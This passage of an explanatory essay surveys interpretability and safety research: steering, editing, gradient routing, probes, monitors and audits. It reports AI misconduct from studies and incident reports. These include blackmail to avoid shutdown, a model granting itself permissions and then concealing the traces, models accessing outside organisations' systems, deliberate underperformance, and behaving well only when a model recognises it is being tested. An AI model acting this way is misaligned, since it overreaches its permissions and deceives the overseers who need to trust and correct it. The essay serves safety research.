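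The same notes describe a test closer to safety work, in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when added. In this one case, the connections were a correct guide to which feature would steer the model.

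### Steering with a forecast of behaviour

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a behaviour may become likely well before it appears in the text. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) distinguishes detection features, which respond to a behaviour already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate what the model is likely to do later. Standard steering vectors come from finished answers, so they capture detection features.

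The team studied six behaviours in four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They cut each response after every sentence, had the model complete it ten times from each cut, and recorded how often the behaviour followed. Small differences in wording could change that rate a lot. In one example, the model complied with a request 70% of the time when it began "Okay, so I need to", but 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to".

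They then trained linear probes to predict these frequencies from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers did worse during the reasoning, but the gap closed as the model neared its answer. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent detection and prediction differently. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that behaviour is predictable, since probes trained only on final answers might do badly on reasoning because it is a different kind of text.

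Their method, Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), steers the model without changing its activations. The model writes several candidates for its next sentence, a probe estimates how likely each is to lead to the behaviour, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest estimate. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
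|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 5.1% | 46.2% | 88.9% |
| Wealth seeking | 15.1% | 43.1% | 81.2% |
| Survival instinct | 22.6% | 47.0% | 78.1% |
| Complying with unsafe requests | 29.0% | 70.2% | 89.5% |
| Following injected instructions | 28.2% | 61.6% | 82.1% |
| Sycophancy | 13.8% | 69.7% | 93.9% |

Effects in the other models were often smaller. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, steering away from injected instructions lowered the rate only from 79.3% to 72.7%.

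For comparison, the team also tried activation steering on the same models, using an ordinary difference of averages. They scaled *v* to the length of the average activation and tried values of *α* from −1.5 to 1.5. In the DeepSeek model, they allowed activation steering to spoil the format of at most an additional 10% of answers. With that limit, FPCG was stronger for three behaviours, about equal for one and slightly weaker for two. Activation steering made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 cases, compared with one for FPCG. In gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours but broke almost all answers for the other three.

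FPCG also spoiled 15% of the DeepSeek model's answers when steering towards sycophancy, which is above the limit set for activation steering, and 18% of gpt-oss-20b's answers when steering towards wealth seeking. Another drawback is that it has to generate several versions of every sentence. Because it only selects among these versions, its success does not show that prediction features cause the behaviour. A separate classifier that forecast the behaviour equally well from the text could steer the model in the same way.

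### Locating a fact and editing it

Earlier work on editing facts also found a gap between locating something in a model and controlling it. Meng and colleagues used their noise-based patching method, causal tracing, to identify certain MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, then changed the weights there to replace facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the tracing results predicted which layers were best to edit. They hardly did, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little effect.

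Tracing measures whether restoring a layer's activations brings back the model's original answer, while an edit succeeds if new weights in that layer produce a new answer. Since all layers add to the same residual stream, a layer that contributes little to recalling a fact may still be able to override it.

Later work suggests that understanding the mechanism in more detail can help. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confined their edits to the components that look up facts. These edits held up better when the question's format changed and were harder to reverse by further training. Tracing alone therefore seems a poor guide to editing, but knowing what a component does can make an edit more robust.

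### Predicting an intervention before making it

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make prediction part of their definition of an interpretable model. Under their **agreement** criterion, an explanation must give the effect of an intervention before anyone applies it:

|observed change in *ℓ*_y − predicted change in *ℓ*_y| ≤ *ξ*,

where *ξ* is the permitted error. The prediction must come from the explanation alone, without running the altered model.

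Their model, Steerling-8B, meets this criterion for one type of intervention because of its design. Just before the output weights, a concept module splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automated system had labelled in the training text. The second, *û*, is a similar sum over concepts that the model learned without labels, and *ε* is whatever remains. The output weights are linear, so a named concept *c* contributes exactly

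*k*_c · (*K*_c · *W*_y)

to the logit of token *y*, where *k*_c is the concept's activation, *K*_c its direction and *W*_y the output weights for *y*. If *k*_c is 0.5 and *K*_c · *W*_y is 2.4, the concept contributes 1.2, and setting *k*_c to zero lowers the logit by exactly 1.2. The remainder *ε* has to keep its original value, because recomputing it from the edited parts would cancel the edit.

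The same calculation can reveal side effects. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing would make unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because those tokens' output weights point away from the concept's direction. The researchers therefore changed the operation to lower only the logits of tokens aligned with the concept.

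The error is zero for edits to the concept module because the algebra of its design guarantees it, so this is not an experimental finding. The zero error does not explain why the transformer below the module activated a concept, or show whether the concept's label is right. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the prediction would still be exact. After a second stage of training, called mid-training, the concepts, including unlabelled ones, accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the logit contributions. When a language model rated how well named concepts matched the tokens they promote most, the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

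The researchers steer whole passages by adding a concept's direction at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The signal passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the module, so the exact formula no longer gives its effect. They tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

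| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the pretrained model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it considerably reduced quality. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered steering in training. During mid-training, they added four short phases in which they inserted concept directions and trained the model to activate the matching concepts and use related words. In a smaller matched experiment, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 with little change in general ability.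 The final model scored 1.148, which is still about what the earlier version achieved with a prompt. Reliable control required extra training even though each concept's direction was available in the weights.

The concept module's effect on performance is hard to isolate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons also reflect differences in data and compute. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. They concluded that the module imposes a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

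### Deciding where a mechanism forms

The extra phases of steering training shaped a mechanism while the model was still learning. **Gradient routing** goes further by choosing which part of the network learns from which data. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In its simplest form, the usual weight update becomes

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · *m*(*z*) ⊙ ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*),

where *η* is the learning rate, *m*(*z*) is a list of zeros and ones chosen for the training example *z*, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A zero prevents the example from changing that weight.

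Suppose a developer wants a model without knowledge of virology. The developer adds spare neurons, lets text about virology update only those neurons, and deletes them after training. If training has confined the knowledge to those neurons, deleting them removes it and leaves the rest of the model largely intact. The developer can predict the effect of the deletion without searching for the knowledge, because the training procedure determined where it would go.

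*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a variant of routing for removing biology knowledge, using a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out biology articles, either alone or together with articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When researchers fine-tuned the model to restore the knowledge, it relearned much more slowly than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Routing was also less affected than filtering by wrongly labelled text. The paper describes the localisation as self-reinforcing, which could explain this. Once one region of the model handles a topic, unlabelled text on that topic may mostly change the same region.

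*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes unwanted behaviour into adapters, small trainable additions to a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. It applies this to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion in previous work. Early work with reinforcement learning used a network with only 273,000 weights, acting in a 5 × 5 grid. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors that label unwanted behaviour systematically miss some cases, which is more realistic than random labelling errors.

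**Data filtering** is meant to stop a mechanism from forming by removing the text a model would learn it from. Barez and colleagues report that in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the capability was hard to bring out with hostile fine-tuning. Unlearning after training can suppress such knowledge without removing it, which makes it easier to recover.

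A follow-up by Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using sparse autoencoders to help label the tokens. This removed the unwanted ability with less damage to useful ones, and it worked better on larger models, across a hundredfold range of scale. Interpretability helped to choose the data, but the filtering itself doesn't require knowing the mechanism it prevents.

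Removing data can also have unintended effects. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of what remained. Adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's about 7.5-fold. A developer who filters data therefore has to test what the model does with the remaining text, as well as whether the targeted knowledge is gone.

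### Training against an internal signal

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, put a concept directly into the training objective:

total loss = task loss + *λ* · violation.

The violation can measure how strongly a model expresses a concept, such as harmful content, or how much its decision relies on one, such as an applicant's gender. A model can represent gender without using it to rank applicants, so a penalty on reliance does not have to erase that information. The method reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion weights without changing the preference data, and preserved their general abilities. In reinforcement learning, it suppressed reward hacking while maintaining performance on the intended task.

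Penalising a model using a probe's score can also make the probe less reliable. Training can lower the score by making the unwanted behaviour rarer, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. In the reward hacking experiments, letting gradients pass through the probe's score substantially degraded the original probe, even when hacking fell. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept. Blocking those gradients left the original probe largely reliable. Developers who train against a probe therefore need to retest it afterwards.

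### A loop for intervening during training

Barez and colleagues propose combining such methods into a loop that operates while a model is still training:

1. **Monitor** a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints, such as a test score or an internal progress measure.
2. **Define** an acceptable range in advance, along with the response if the quantity leaves it.
3. **Intervene** when that happens, for instance by changing the data or the architecture, or by returning to an earlier checkpoint.
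4. **Re-evaluate** the model, and check that the unwanted ability does not return as training continues.

They report that no published system runs this whole loop at scale. They say persona vectors cover each step, but only during fine-tuning.

The steps are difficult to connect. A developer defining a useful range needs a signal that still works when the training settings change, but Howe's fixed warning time failed when the learning rate was halved. Intervening on the data requires knowing which examples matter, but removing the most influential examples of bad career advice prevented only a small part of the misalignment. Barez and colleagues also consider it an open question whether data filtering stays effective and affordable for the largest models. Stronger safeguards seem possible, since OpenAI's gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models, but OpenAI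 has not fully disclosed how it trained them.

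## What does this contribute to transparency and safety?

Evidence from a model's internals can help people explain an incident, detect a problem while the model is in use, or give assurance about cases nobody has tested. Developers already use it to investigate incidents and to audit models before release. Assurance is much harder because it concerns everything a model might do rather than a single incident.

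### The evidence each use needs

Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule and then deletes a log file. An investigator finds that a feature for concealment was active at that moment, and concludes that the agent deleted the file to hide what it had done. The evidence is only an association, since the feature might be active whenever the model reads about deleted logs. To test the causal claim, the investigator would restart the run from just before the deletion, suppress the feature, and see whether the model still deletes the file.

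Models choose their words partly at random, so this test takes many reruns. For example, the model might delete the log in 80 of 100 ordinary reruns but in only 15 of 100 with the feature suppressed. If it still deletes the log in about 80 of 100 reruns when the investigator suppresses random directions of the same size, the feature probably contributed to the deletion.

A monitor can detect a problem without anyone knowing the cause, but it needs a low error rate in realistic use. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Because fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms are correct, a monitor that performs very well on a balanced test set can be of little use in practice.

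Assurance requires evidence that something will not happen. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1% on cases drawn the same way as the tests. To extend that estimate to other kinds of cases, a developer needs an explanation of the model's behaviour that also holds for those cases and rules out other ways the same failure could happen.

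A good explanation of one incident is not enough to prevent or predict similar ones. It identifies one route to the behaviour, but the model may have others, just as a network with two redundant components keeps working when a researcher removes one. The investigator also chose the explanation knowing how the run ended. A feature that explains the incident may also be active in thousands of harmless runs that nobody examined, in which case it would have been a poor predictor.

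### What developers do with internal evidence now

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and on monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. It also studies how models generalise from their training, partly to anticipate how future training will affect their alignment.

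One reason for the change is that what a model writes may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, contains several examples of internal evidence about unwanted behaviour. In one, described in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026), an early version of the model inserted code to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a tool that translates activations into words labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection".

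Transformer concludes from such cases that the model knew it was breaking the rules. The features and the translation make the innocent account less plausible, but they are only observations and don't show that the model would have left the traces in place if the concealment feature had been inactive. In another case, the model emptied some files it had no tool to delete, even though a feature for guilt and shame was active.

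The translation tool, a natural language autoencoder, has two parts. One turns an activation into a description in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The training rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation, but it doesn't directly reward them for being true. A description could include an invented detail and still score well if the second part has learned to ignore or reinterpret that detail.

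Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

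This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading. The 8% is a less certain estimate of how the model behaves outside tests, because the steering only partly removed the recognition and may have affected the model in other ways. A comparison with steering along random directions would help separate these effects. The result also does not show that the tests cover the situations that matter, so even a rate of 0% after steering would not have given assurance about new situations.

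### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents Anthropic knew of at the time to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. The two problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic found the fourth case after publishing this analysis.

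Evidence for such a conclusion can come from a model's written reasoning and its answers to later questions, as in the case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026), the model considered that its target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the target as something built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. It never answered that the machine probably belonged to an outsider.

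These figures show only that the model treated the machine as a legitimate target. They come from the model's text, although Lindsey lists the assessment among investigations that the interpretability team has invested heavily in. Written reasoning can leave out considerations that affected a decision, and later answers may be reconstructions. The figures also don't show whether the model would have stopped if it had recognised the owner as a third party. Investigators could test this by restarting the run with clear evidence of ownership in the text, or by strengthening an internal representation of "outside organisation" if they can find one. It makes sense to try changing the text first, because that is easier to interpret than editing activations.

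Anthropic also reported finding no evidence that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). This is reassuring only to the extent that the investigation was likely to find such evidence if it existed.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed and discovered only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no further incident of similar or worse severity. The wider search makes another such incident in those transcripts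 much less likely, but it gives little evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no sign of internet access, or about what later models will do.

### Are internal methods better than simpler ones?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this expectation was mostly wrong, and that results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The team still considers the autoencoders useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for.

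The team also blames its own way of measuring progress. It had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for practical use. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly reports that, across the wider field, attempts to use such features for practical work, including lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler methods.

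These results count against only one way of reading activations, not all internal monitoring, since the ordinary probes in the comparison read activations too. For many purposes, though, the main alternative to internal monitoring is a second language model that reads the first one's output and written reasoning. It can use all the visible text, explain in words why it raised an alarm, and work without access to the first model's weights.

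An internal monitor is most likely to add information when the model's output omits something important. *AI safety tests have a new problem* (The Decoder, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model refused to blackmail an engineer and gave ethical reasons without mentioning that it might be in a test, but its translated activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The autoencoder's measure of test recognition was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while the rate at which the model mentioned being tested was near zero in most of the 16.

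This gap is a reason not to rely on text alone, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate. Nobody knows in which runs the model really represented the situation as a test, so some of the internal detections could be false. Where researchers did know the right answers, text has sometimes been more accurate than internals, as it was for the models that wrote conclusions from given premises. But any reader could see those models' failures, and safety monitors also have to catch failures that a model conceals.

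A fairer comparison would run both monitors on the same labelled cases, set them to the same rate of false alarms, and record which failures each one catches. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful runs and a probe catches 70. If the probe catches 15 of the 20 runs that the text monitor missed, using both catches 95. If it catches only 2 of those 20, using both catches 82, and the extra false alarms may not be worth it. A developer deciding whether to add a probe therefore needs to know how much the two monitors' mistakes overlap, as well as their separate scores.

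Researchers can also test causes by editing a model's written reasoning. The Decoder reports that covert rule-breaking increased when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed signs of test awareness from models' reasoning, and decreased when they added such signs. This supports much the same causal conclusion as the steering of Sonnet 4.5, without changing any activations. The method works only while a model's decisions depend on what it writes, and the same study documented exceptions. One model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones.

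### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The disappointing results contributed to a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering. Under the approach it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and test their progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for that problem. They start with simple methods such as prompting, probing and reading the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises designing new methods only after these have failed.

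A proxy task is worthwhile only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the real goal. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests meets this standard fairly well, because Anthropic needed to know how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Reconstructing activations more accurately does not, because the team couldn't say what it would gain from a smaller error.

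The DeepMind team doesn't claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop. Nanda, who leads the team, is more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the pragmatic approach, citing Newton and Darwin to argue that the most important discoveries rarely come from researchers who can say in advance how their work will be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements. Both can be right, since a field can pursue both kinds of research, but the disagreement matters to a team that has to choose one.

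*the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the approach selects the wrong research. Methods that use model internals take extra work, and if researchers judge them only against methods that don't, the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they increase anyone's understanding. The essay gives the example of natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of activations may be hallucinated, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description.

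The best argument for the ambitious aim is that assurance that a model has no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour requires accounting for the parts nobody thought to probe. A probe for known kinds of deception can catch more cases of those kinds, but it can't rule out others. Proxy tasks have the same limit, because someone has to think of each one. Supporters of the pragmatic approach can answer that a partial method available now reduces risk more than a complete one that may never arrive. That is a sound reason to choose partial methods, but their results still don't provide this assurance.

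Some researchers reject the choice between the two camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic camp with keeping research tied to actual behaviour and data, but argues that each camp misses something. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the premise that understanding has had little practical benefit. Its examples include the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is a practical benefit, but a better design is not evidence that the resulting model is safe.

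### Are neurons more legible than researchers believed?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the ambitious aim may be much more achievable than most researchers think. Many had stopped studying single neurons because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. Cammarata helped propose this hypothesis but now thinks researchers misread the evidence.

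In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's argument that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have one central concept with offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". He says a well-known neuron in an image model that seemed to detect both cats and cars was responding to a V shape.

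In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights. He also argues that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to explain, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. A concept such as deception might consist of smaller parts that a single probe for "deception" would not distinguish.

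This is a working hypothesis. Cammarata himself says it is highly speculative that such explanations might be most of what the field needs, and he left the details of the results on the largest models to a companion paper. A researcher could also find a unifying concept for any set of examples by making the concept broad enough. One of Cammarata's neurons is supposed to track righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive alternative. To test such a label, a researcher could write it down, use it to predict which new texts will activate the neuron and how suppressing the neuron will change the output, and compare the results with those for a deliberately wrong label.

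Some OpenAI employees called the post a possible turning point in the history of deep learning, while several interpretability researchers were much less excited. Mowshowitz considers it good and important work, but warns that it did not raise the share of interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90% on a comparable measure, and that it does not mean interpretability is about to be solved. Dean Ball, one of the enthusiasts at OpenAI, is more cautious in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), where he acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

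Even if the estimates hold, a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them produce a decision together. The unexplained 2–4% is also a large number of poles: 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with a million neurons, each with two poles. This gap may not matter when explaining an incident, if the important neurons are among the explained ones, but it weakens a claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because any unexplained pole could be part of one.

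### Interpretability as evidence for an audit

Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model can itself be a form of evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They connect each requirement with a different purpose:

- **Falsifiable** claims help developers fix a known fault. A developer who blames a certain feature has to state beforehand what changing it should do and what result would prove the claim wrong.
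- **Reproducible** claims help to find faulty reasoning behind answers that look right. The same mechanism should turn up across runs and small changes to the input, or the finding may be noise.
- **Predictive** claims help to anticipate failures. From a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, researchers should be able to say which untested inputs will cause trouble.

These purposes correspond roughly to explaining an incident, detecting a problem and giving assurance. Lee and colleagues judge that many current explanations fail even the requirement for fixing faults, because changing one feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing a different feature. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer who had presented that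 feature as a general safeguard would have been wrong, even though the finding was correct for chats.

An outside auditor can't check such claims by reading the developer's report. The table shows what checking four typical claims would take.

| Developer's claim | What an auditor could do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| This feature led the model to conceal its action | Rerun the episode with the feature suppressed, and with random directions suppressed | The exact checkpoint, transcript, instructions and tools, and permission to edit activations |
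| This probe detects hidden misbehaviour | Test it on new cases and count misses and false alarms | The probe, its training examples, and activations from realistic use |
| This training data caused the fault | Remove the data, retrain, and compare with removing random data | The data, an earlier checkpoint, the training settings and enough computing power |
| The model has no mechanism for this behaviour | Search for other routes and test predictions on unfamiliar inputs | The weights, the complete explanation and a record of what it leaves out |

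The auditor needs to test the exact checkpoint involved. The Opus 4.6 incident involved an early version, so testing the released model could give a different result. The auditor also needs to know how many features and prompts the developer tried before reporting a success, and should choose some of the test cases independently. All this could be done on the developer's computers, without the auditor taking a copy of the weights.

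Outside reviewers have had much less access than this. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. From the written report, they could judge only whether the reasoning followed from the evidence it described, and they could not rerun any experiments.

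Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require independent testing and to give evaluators access like that of employees. To check interpretability claims, evaluators would need permission to intervene on the model and, for claims about training, to repeat parts of the training with different data. An evaluator who could attend meetings and read internal documents but couldn't run these experiments would still rely on the developer's account of what happens inside the model.
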